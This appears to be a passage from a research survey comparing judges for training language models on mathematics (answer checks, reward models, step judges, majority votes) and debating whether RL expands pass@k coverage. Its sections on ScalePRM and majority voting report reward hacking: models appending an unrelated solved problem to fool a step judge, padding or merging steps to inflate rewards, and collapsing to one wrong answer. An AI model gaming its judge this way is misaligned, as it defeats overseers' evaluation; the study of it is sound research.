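Most of the evidence for the three views comes from experiments that differ in several ways at once. For example, Pang and colleagues used an exact check and Wolf and colleagues used a learned reward model, but their runs also differed in other ways. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, with the same number of samples and rounds and the same amount of computation, and change only the judge. It would also run long enough for a decline to appear, use several random seeds, and report the judge's score next to true accuracy, since accuracy alone can't reveal overoptimization.

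In mathematics, true accuracy nearly always means the score on new problems when only the final answers are checked. That gives the exact check a small advantage, because training and testing use the same measure. If a learned judge led to sounder reasoning but the same answers, the score would not reflect the improvement. None of the experiments below meets every condition.

### One round with different judges

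Tu and colleagues come close to changing only the judge, though in just one round of DPO. They sampled solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems from Qwen2.5-7B and had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, label each step as correct or incorrect. They kept a solution only if these labels agreed with the answer key, with either no faulty steps and the right answer or at least one faulty step and a wrong answer. On this data they trained an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution, and a process reward model, which scores each step and uses the lowest step score as the solution's score.

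Each model then wrote eight new solutions to every MATH training problem. The preference pair was a random right solution and a random wrong one when answer labels were the judge, and the highest- and lowest-scoring solutions when a reward model was. A fourth version added pairs in which the rejected response was a wrong solution that the process reward model had overrated and the preferred response was the highest-scoring right one. If five of the eight solutions are right, for example, any wrong solution among the top five scores counts as overrated. The table gives average greedy accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math and Gaokao-2023-EN, a set of Chinese exam questions in English.

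| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer labels | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| Process reward model | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Process reward model with overrated negatives | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

The starting model mattered far more than the judge. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.5 to 7.3 points, Qwen2.5-3B about 5, and Llama at most 1.1. Each average for Qwen2.5-7B has a standard error of about one point, so the last version's 1-point lead over plain answer labels could easily be noise.

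This was about as easy a test as a learned judge could have. The answer key had already filtered the reward model's training data, so the reward model contained much of the key's information. It graded solutions to problems it had trained on, and for Qwen2.5-7B those solutions came from the same model as its training data. The comparison was made after one round, so the model being trained had no chance to move towards whatever the judge overrated. Tu and colleagues also changed more than the judge. Only the reward model can form a pair from eight correct solutions, so the runs probably used somewhat different sets of problems.

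They also ran three rounds in which they updated both the process reward model and Qwen2.5-7B. In each round, the current model wrote one solution per MATH problem, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the steps, and the reward model trained on those labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. The reward model also got better at finding errors in ProcessBench solutions. This fits Gao and colleagues' argument for retraining the judge as the model changes. But there was no matching run with answer labels or a frozen reward model, so we can't tell how much the retraining contributed.

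To see how accurate the verdicts need to be, Tu and colleagues reversed a random share $\varepsilon$ of the preference pairs in the version with overrated negatives. Reversing a small share did little harm, but accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 dropped significantly as the share grew. The pairwise loss partly explains this. At the start of training, reversing a pair reverses its gradient, so the expected first update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean one. It is 80% of the clean update when 10% of pairs are reversed and zero when half are, which leaves only noise.

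### The same methods on mathematics and on chat

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with both kinds of judge, each on a different task. On mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the answer key. On user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. They also varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the samples. In offline DPO, every sample came from the starting model. In online DPO, they updated the copy after every training step, and in what they call semi-online DPO, they updated it less often.

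The length of a round in this scheme is the number of steps between updates. With 64 mathematics problems per step, 100 steps cover 6,400 problems, about as many as one pass through the MATH training set. But the problems came from a much larger pool of about 260,000, so the runs repeated problems far less often.

| Training | MATH-500, answer check as judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, reward model as judge (%) |
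|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, new samples every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new samples every 5 steps | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

GPT-4o judged these win rates, which are corrected for length. Under both judges, newer samples helped considerably, but their exact age made little difference. On mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, whereas with the reward model, an interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use. The exact check may partly explain this difference, but the chat runs also had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps meant about three passes over the same data, and they used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which let the model move further from the reference.

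How the trainer used the exact verdicts mattered little. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one, instead of using one random pair per problem, made no substantial difference, and neither did combining the pairwise loss with GRPO. Adding an NLL term brought no benefit, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the chosen solutions not losing much probability in their runs. This is consistent with the idea that frequent new samples and an NLL term both prevent such a loss of probability.

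Training failed in opposite ways under the two judges. With the reward model, responses grew longer, because Athene-RM-8B tends to score long responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score. With the answer check, responses sometimes became extremely short, and accuracy on validation problems fell too. Early in training, the model's short solutions were right more often than its long ones. Training therefore favored short solutions, and it did so far too strongly in runs where the reference model stayed fixed, even though the check had made no mistakes. Updating the reference model along with the sampling model prevented the collapse in length and accuracy.

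Entropy also fell sharply on mathematics in all the runs with updated samples, and less on chat. A binary reward may concentrate the model on fewer solutions, but mathematics may also allow fewer good responses than an open-ended request.

Training on chat with the reward model alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the starting model had already trained on mathematics, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, a loss larger than the gain from that training. But a single run that mixed both tasks, each with its own judge, reached 57.3% on MATH-500 and a 65.6% win rate. Training with the reward model therefore didn't prevent good mathematics results when the answer check still judged the mathematics problems. A clean test would compare the two judges on the same mathematics problems, but the reward model never judged those problems in these runs.

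### A step judge against the answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) made that comparison over a long run in *ScalePRM*. Rahman also led the study of deliberately wrong labels in the previous section. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions to 113,000 problems so that it wrote in clearly marked steps, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. One run used a final-answer check, and others used learned judges that never had access to an answer key.

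To build these judges, they had Qwen3-32B review about 64,000 solutions 16 times each and took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write reviews that matched the majority votes. One judge gave only a verdict on each step, and the other also explained each verdict. Both ended with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which served as the reward.

Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% before reinforcement learning, 43.9% with the final-answer check, 44.1% with the step judge that gave no explanations, and 47.4% with the step judge that did. Training with a step judge that had no answer key therefore worked at least as well as training with the final-answer check. A run with coin-flip rewards stayed at its starting level, which matters because Qwen models have sometimes improved under rewards unrelated to correctness.

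The 3.5-point lead is somewhat uncertain because three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. The lead on each of the two AIME sets is a single problem. On the three larger benchmarks, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, the averages are 56.1% and 53.7%, a lead of 2.4 points. The ScalePRM paper also reports averages of 41.1% and 38% over MATH-500 and the two AIME sets. These don't match its own scores on those benchmarks, but the gap is about 3 points whether it is calculated from the reported averages or from the individual scores.

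If the lead is real, one explanation supports the view that the answer check is a flawed proxy. A judge that reads the steps can reject false positives, which the answer check must accept. An answer key can even make a step judge worse. When Qwen3-32B saw the reference answer while reviewing, it tended to pass faulty steps in solutions with right answers and to reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. Judges trained on those reviews scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 for judges trained on majority votes without the key. (The score is an F1, which balances finding errors against raising false alarms.)

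The other explanation is that the learned judge passed on knowledge from a larger model. Its labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model that reviewed every solution 16 times, so the two runs differed in both computation and outside information. Counting false positives among the two trained models' correct answers would help decide between the explanations. If reading the steps explains the difference, the model trained with the step judge should have fewer false positives.

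### How the model exploited the step judge

That result depended on restrictions the researchers added after earlier runs failed. In those runs, the model learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. The judge assessed the appended problem and gave the maximum reward, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it stopped this. A final-answer check would rarely reward this trick, because the answer to the appended problem would seldom match the key.

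Other failures came from rewarding individual steps. One version combined the judge's final verdict $y$, which is 0 or 1, with the share of steps it marked correct. For a solution with $k$ correct steps out of $n$, the reward was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. For example, a wrong solution with five steps, one of them faulty, gets a reward of 0.32. Splitting the correct steps until there are 20 steps in total raises the reward to 0.38 without fixing the error.

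GRPO can amplify a gain as small as 0.06 because it divides by the standard deviation within each group of solutions. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong and half of them use the trick, those eight get an advantage of 1 and the others −1, the same as if eight had been right and eight wrong under an answer check. An answer check would have provided no reward signal for this group. A graded judge therefore gives the model something to learn from on problems it can't solve, and in this case the model learned to pad its solutions.

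Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its entire solution into one step, which earned the full reward of 1 if the judge accepted it. So two step rewards, both meant to encourage careful reasoning, pushed the model in opposite directions. The ScalePRM paper gives clear evidence that reinforcement learning can find such loopholes in mathematics, and that a learned judge can work well once someone has closed them. However, the researchers found each loophole only after a model had exploited it. They recognized the worst case by its collapsing test accuracy, which they could measure only because the test problems had an answer key.

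### Majority votes over twenty steps

A judge can also work without an answer key or any learned network. In majority-vote training, a program compares each answer with the most frequent answer among the model's samples. The comparison is exact, but the most frequent answer is only as reliable as the model.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this judge in an unusually well-matched comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with GRPO, scoring samples against the real answers in one run and against majority votes in the other. Both runs used the same 256 problems at each step and 16 samples per problem. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 26.2 points with real answers and 23.7 points with votes.

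The gap was wider when the test score used the majority answer over 64 samples per problem. That score rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with real answers as the judge, but only to 77.2% with votes as the judge. Training on votes mainly made the model give its existing majority answer more often, as sharpening predicts, but it also corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

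Votes worked surprisingly well, given that the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 problems in the first batch. Wilson and colleagues explain this by the combined effect of the whole batch. All the problems change the same parameters, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the gradient errors on different problems point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. The useful parts of the gradients partly point the same way, so they add up.

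The simplest case is random noise. Flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, as with Tu and colleagues' reversed pairs. This shrinks the expected update without changing its direction.

More generally, take $B$ vectors of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is $\rho$. The length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\big)}.$$

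The table applies this formula to invented but realistic values, with $\rho = 0.02$ for the correct gradients.

| | 256 problems, 76 wrong votes | 1,024 problems, 304 wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of correct gradients | 39.5 | 148 |
| Sum of unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$) | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| Sum of errors with a shared direction ($\rho = 0.04$) | 17.4 | 63 |

When errors are unrelated, the ratio of error to signal falls from 0.22 to 0.12 as the batch grows, but when they share a direction, it stays at about 0.43 at any batch size. So how often errors occur matters less than whether they resemble each other.

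To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the update that various rewards would produce on the same samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared each with the update from real answers and corrected for sampling noise, so a cosine of 1 means the same expected direction. (Estimates can come out slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Solutions with a wrong reward (%) | Cosine with the real-answer update |
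|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Real answers, flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Real answers, flipped according to length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (the model's confidence in its own response) | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

The effect is clearest with the two kinds of flipped labels, which each made 20.4% of the rewards wrong. Random flips preserved the direction, while flips that favoured short wrong solutions over long right ones ruined it. The majority vote's cosine was indistinguishable from 1 on all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested.

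This result directly measures what the case for exact checks had only assumed, that a learned judge's errors are systematic. The reward model's update was about 11 degrees from the answer check's, and its errors shared a direction, so a larger batch would not remove the difference. But the angle is small, and the comparison treats the answer check as the truth. A judge that correctly penalized the answer check's false positives would also have a cosine below 1, and the ScalePRM results suggest that such a difference can even help.

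For repeated self-training, errors must also cancel from one step to the next. Over nine steps of majority-vote training, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Reusing problems could make them accumulate faster still, because the same wrong answer may win the vote each time. Labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but gave much less of the correct update. This is evidence against labelling a whole dataset by vote once and then training on it for a long time.

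### Longer runs without an answer key

Majority voting often fails in longer runs. The ScalePRM paper also tried it as a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 solutions per vote. Accuracy stayed close to that of the answer-key run at first, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the model had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems and saw a similar collapse on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B after about 500 steps. They cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) as an earlier report of reward hacking and collapse in such prolonged training.

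The rewards explain why the runs separate. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to a problem, and $p_{y^*}$ the probability of the correct one. With a large group of samples, the expected rewards are

$$\text{answer key: } p_{y^*}, \qquad \text{majority vote: } \max_a\, p_a.$$

The reward for matching the correct answer reaches 1 only if the model always answers correctly, while the reward for matching the model's most common answer reaches 1 whenever the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Early in training, the most common answer is often correct, so both rewards reinforce the same answer. Later, the model can still gain reward on the remaining problems by giving the same wrong answer every time. Once it does, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer moves the model away from that answer.

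Reference answers that change with the model seem to be more dangerous than fixed answers that are wrong. In the previous section, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics with 70% of the reference answers wrong. Those answers stayed fixed, so the model could not earn a higher reward just by agreeing with itself. It can under majority voting, where its own samples determine the reference answers.

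Self-certainty failed more consistently, eventually leading to collapse in every model and subject that Rahman and colleagues tried. This agrees with the lower cosine that Wilson and colleagues measured for it, since judging by confidence favours the same kind of response on every problem.

Some models did improve under majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on both mathematics and science, probably because its extensive mathematical pretraining made its majority answers more reliable. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from votes on mathematics until it received the same extra training on mathematics and written-out reasoning that had helped it cope with wrong labels. Extra mathematics training followed by fine-tuning on short solutions, without the reasoning, did not help. Because majority voting uses the model's own answers to judge its work, preparing the model also improves the judge.

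In Wilson and colleagues' run, the gap between proxy and gold reward widened before any collapse. The vote reward started 9 points above true accuracy on the training problems. After 20 steps the gap was 15 points in the majority-vote run, but it stayed at 9 to 10 in the run with real answers. Training accuracy alone would have given little sign of this, since it was indistinguishable between the two runs for the first 15 steps, and the gap can't be measured without an answer key.

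These long runs update the model hundreds of times, each time on new samples. Experiments with STaR, ReST-EM and iterative RPO usually have only a few rounds, and matched comparisons of judges over several rounds are rare. Song and colleagues' GSM8K experiment comes closest to one. In that experiment, using an imperfect judge reduced pass@k over the rounds, while checking against the correct answers did not.

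A few rounds may not be enough to expose a faulty judge. Suppose one sample in a thousand contains a trick that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts half of all other samples. If the model learns to match the accepted samples, and the judge still accepts half of the other samples on new problems, the odds of the trick double each round. The trick then appears in about 1.6% of samples after four rounds and in about half of them after ten. A single step of online training changes the odds much less than a whole round does, but a long run has hundreds of steps.

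## Whether more rounds solve new problems or repeat known solutions more reliably

When accuracy stops rising over the rounds, the model may already be solving every problem it can, or it may still be failing on problems it sometimes gets right. Pass@1 looks the same in both cases, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, can help tell them apart.

Suppose training only moves probability towards solutions that the starting model $M_0$ could already find within $k$ samples. The best possible result is a model that solves each of those problems on the first try, so after any number of rounds $T$,

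$$\text{pass@1}(M_T) \leq \text{pass@}k(M_0).$$

This limit would hold under any judge. A better judge could bring the model closer to it, but after reaching it, the model would need outside knowledge to improve further. If training can instead add solutions the starting model could not find, more rounds or different problems might end a plateau.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that such a limit holds for reinforcement learning with an exact check. They note that the claim is meaningful only for realistic values of $k$, since random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They test up to 1,024 samples.

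### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

The unbiased estimator from the first section uses $n$ samples per problem and gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a correct one. If one of 1,024 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@256 is 25%, because a random group of 256 has a one in four chance of including it. If $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 100% even when only one sample is correct, so a single lucky answer counts as a solved problem. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

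A test with two problems shows how the two measures can diverge. Before training, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%.

| $k$ | Pass@k before training (%) | Pass@k after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 8 | 55 | 50 |
| 64 | 86 | 53 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Pass@1 almost triples, but the untrained model does better from eight samples on. The difference disappears at 10,000 samples, because training made the second solution rarer without removing it. Training can also make a problem look newly solved when the model could already solve it once in 10,000 tries. If training raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 on that problem goes from 2.5% to 92%. Pass@k roughly counts the problems with a success rate above $1/k$.

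### Evidence from a few rounds

Singh and colleagues compared PaLM 2-L before and after ReST-EM, sampling at a temperature of 1.0. The trained model had a higher pass@$k$ at every $k$ they tested, and the gap was usually largest at $k = 1$. Its majority-vote accuracy on MATH with 64 samples also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8%. They grouped the MATH questions by how often the original model solved them. Success rates rose in every group, including questions it solved less than 25% of the time, but the largest gains were on questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

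These results show that ReST-EM did not simply make common solutions more likely at the expense of rare ones. It still may not have solved any problems that the original model could not, because pass@k would also rise if the success rate per attempt went from 0.5% to 2% on many hard problems. Singh and colleagues also say that the trained model's pass@1 may not catch up with pass@k when $k$ is large.

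Tu and colleagues measured pass@8 in their one-round comparison of judges. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on two of their benchmarks. The last row gives results for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's solutions.

| Training | MATH-500, greedy (%) | MATH-500, pass@8 (%) | Minerva Math, greedy (%) | Minerva Math, pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 87.8 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
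| DPO, answer labels | 74.2 | 87.6 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| DPO, outcome reward model | 73.6 | 88.8 | 23.9 | 47.7 |
| DPO, process reward model | 74.6 | 88.6 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| DPO, process reward model with overrated negatives | 75.8 | 88.8 | 25.9 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's solutions | 72.6 | 87.4 | 27.9 | 51.4 |

With answer labels as the judge, one round of DPO raised greedy accuracy on MATH-500 by 10 points, while pass@8 fell by one problem. With reward models as the judge, pass@8 rose by four or five problems, which is within sampling error. On GSM8K, training with answer labels raised greedy accuracy from 86.4% to 89.8% and left pass@8 almost unchanged at 97.3%. So on these two datasets, with either kind of judge, the training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within eight tries.

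Minerva Math is an exception, since pass@8 rose under every judge. The model started with a much lower score there and had more room to improve. But the gains range from 2 to 12 points and greedy accuracy shows no matching pattern, so some of the gains are probably noise.

Later rounds on MATH-500 continued to improve single answers but not the majority vote. When Tu and colleagues retrained the process reward model between rounds, greedy accuracy rose from 71.8% after the first round to 75.0% after the third, while the majority vote over 256 samples went from 82.2% to 81.4%. On Minerva Math, the vote kept rising, from 33.8% to 39.8%. Pang and colleagues also saw a large increase in the voted score on GSM8K, so votes don't always stay flat while single answers improve.

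### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues tested much larger values of $k$. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as $k$ increased to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

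Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. On a range of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

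| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Over the first 150 steps, test pass@1 rose 14.9 points and test pass@256 fell only 0.8. Over the remaining 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4. With 128 problems per step, the model went through its training set about 29 times, and by the end it did much better on training problems than on test problems. Overfitting may therefore explain much of the drop in pass@256.

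The early results also include exceptions to the claim that base models always do better at large $k$. Training with each of six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, raised pass@256 on MATH-500 slightly above the base model's, to between 96.4% and 97.4%. Three of the six also matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems.

The limit on pass@1 also can't explain why these gains slowed. Test pass@1 was flattening near 28%, even though the base model could solve 69% of the problems within 256 samples. On the training problems, a single perfect round of ReST-EM would reach roughly the base model's pass@256, yet 450 steps of GRPO reached only 42.5%. Even if training can only draw on what the base model can already do, this run left most of that unused.

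### Longer training and harder tasks

*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is the main work supporting the view that further training can solve new problems. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, it reports that prolonged training can broaden coverage, mostly where the base model's coverage starts low. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the dispute as unresolved and cites evidence that reinforcement learning barely changes the model's token probabilities at most positions. Some researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can't introduce new reasoning.

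That inference is weak, because small changes can compound over a solution. If a solution depends on five choices that the base model gets right 10% of the time each, the model finds it about once in 100,000 tries. Raising each choice to 90% gives a success rate of 59%, even though the base model could already make each choice.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. However, on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, but its pass@1 fell.

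They also compared Qwen's strategies on 240 questions, using 16 responses per question before training and 16 after. An LLM grouped the responses by their main strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic reduction. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to that question. These strategies may not be new to the model, because 16 responses have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time. A second batch of base responses would be a useful comparison.

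Their theory explains how coverage can rise or fall without any new strategies. They treat a solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Under simplifying assumptions, training keeps only the strategies that the most relevant training problems support, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. Suppose the base model uses algebra on 90% of its attempts at a test problem, search on 8% and a diagram on 2%, and only the diagram works. If the training problems support search and diagrams equally, the success rate rises from 2% to $2/(8+2) = 20\%$. If they support algebra and search, it falls to zero. Pass@64 would rise from 73% to almost 100% in the first case and fall to zero in the second.

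*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems individually. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is a common name for training with an exact check. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had not solved in 256 samples before, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so average pass@256 fell.

A little calculus shows why this happens. If a problem has success rate $p$, the effect of a small increase in $p$ on pass@k is

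$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to a problem's success rate $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 256$, this is about 198 at $p = 0.001$ and less than $10^{-12}$ at $p = 1/8$. Further training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight tries can therefore add almost nothing to that problem's pass@256. It still changes the shared parameters, however, and may lower the success rate on problems the model rarely solves. When the researchers trained only on a group labelled 0/8, presumably problems with no correct solution in eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

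Some problems are newly solved by chance rather than because the model changed. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, there is a 46% chance that 256 samples all fail, and a 54% chance that the next 256 include a success. So even if training does nothing, some problems will seem to become solvable and others unsolvable.

As with STaR, the main obstacle is finding a first correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems for which the model finds none are those that most require new reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that training without outside exploration mostly changes the probabilities of solutions the model can already produce. It recommends concentrating probability on fewer solutions for easy problems and preserving variety for problems at the edge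 of the model's ability.

Results from a trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) suggest that coverage may change in two phases. Pass@1024 rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets the early phase as an expansion of what the model can do, but also describes the reasoning patterns the model discovered as dormant since pretraining. Both sides could accept that description, since they disagree mainly about whether a solution too rare to appear in 1,024 samples counts as something the model could already do.

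### Ceilings fitted to long runs

If training has a ceiling, a long run should approach it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to such runs, using 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and 16 samples per problem. They model the average pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ as

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

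where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, about 3.5 times as long as the ProRL run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. The curve's ceiling, $A$, depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different loss function also raised it substantially. Most other changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

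This is strong evidence that a plateau isn't necessarily the limit of the starting model's knowledge. Higher numerical precision raised the ceiling by 9 points without adding knowledge or changing the judge. But the ceiling, $A$, is a limit on pass@1, and Khatri and colleagues did not compare it with the base model's pass@k. The ceilings at both precisions could therefore lie below the limit that Yue and colleagues propose.

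The formula also shows that a slow gain can easily look like a plateau. With $B = 1$, the model has made 90% of its total gain at $9C_{\text{mid}}$, and using another $C_{\text{mid}}$ of compute adds less than 1% of the total. But fitting this formula always produces a ceiling, because the formula assumes one. Cheng and colleagues also tried a log-linear curve, under which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. How well their curves predicted later training depended on the training data and the test domain, so a good fit in one setting doesn't establish a ceiling in general.

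### Luck, temperature, format and memory

Large values of $k$ give a model many chances to reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, and a base model with more varied answers may benefit most. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, with 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model had valid solutions to five of six and the trained model to four of six.

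These checks make luck an unlikely explanation on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. However, Mang and colleagues found that requiring valid reasoning removed more than half of a trained model's apparent coverage on AIME, so small differences at $k = 1{,}024$ are weak evidence unless the reasoning is checked.

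The sampling temperature could also favour one model. Yue and colleagues sampled both models at 0.6, which may hide rare solutions in a trained model whose outputs already vary less. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. Singh and colleagues sampled at 1.0, so the opposite results for ReST-EM may partly reflect a different temperature, as well as a different model and training method.

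Learning the answer format can inflate gains in pass@1. Yue and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B no worked examples, and its MATH-500 score rose from 34.5% to 74.4% after 150 training steps. Tu and colleagues prompted the same base model to reason step by step and box its answer, and its score rose from 64.2% to 74.2% after one round of DPO. Greedy decoding probably accounts for part of the difference in starting scores, but much of the 40-point gain in the first experiment may have come from learning to present answers properly. Learning the format could also explain some of the early rise in pass@1024 in the *Ring-Zero* run.

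If the base model saw a benchmark's answers during pretraining, some of its rare successes may come from recall. Pass@k would then overstate how many problems it can work out, and the proposed limit would be too high. This risk is lower in Yue and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, which used problems from August 2024 to January 2025. For mathematics, the best evidence is Wen and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2025, which favoured the trained model.

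### What applies to methods with a few rounds

STaR without hints and ReST-EM also depend on finding a first correct solution, but methods with a few rounds don't necessarily draw far fewer samples than online reinforcement learning. Three rounds of ReST-EM with 32 samples give each MATH problem 96 attempts, and Pang and colleagues' four rounds on GSM8K gave each problem 120. Yue and colleagues' 450 GRPO steps gave each training problem about 230. If the success rate stayed at 0.1% per attempt, the chances of finding at least one correct solution to a problem would be 9%, 11% and 21%, respectively. The larger difference is that GRPO updates the model hundreds of times while collecting those samples, so success on one problem has more opportunities to help with another.

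How problems are weighted matters under both approaches. ReST-EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem, which gives rarely solved problems more influence and, according to the derivative above, should help pass@k. It also trains only on correct solutions, whereas DPO and GRPO make wrong ones less likely as well. Either difference might help explain why ReST-EM raised pass@k, but Singh and colleagues did not test them separately.

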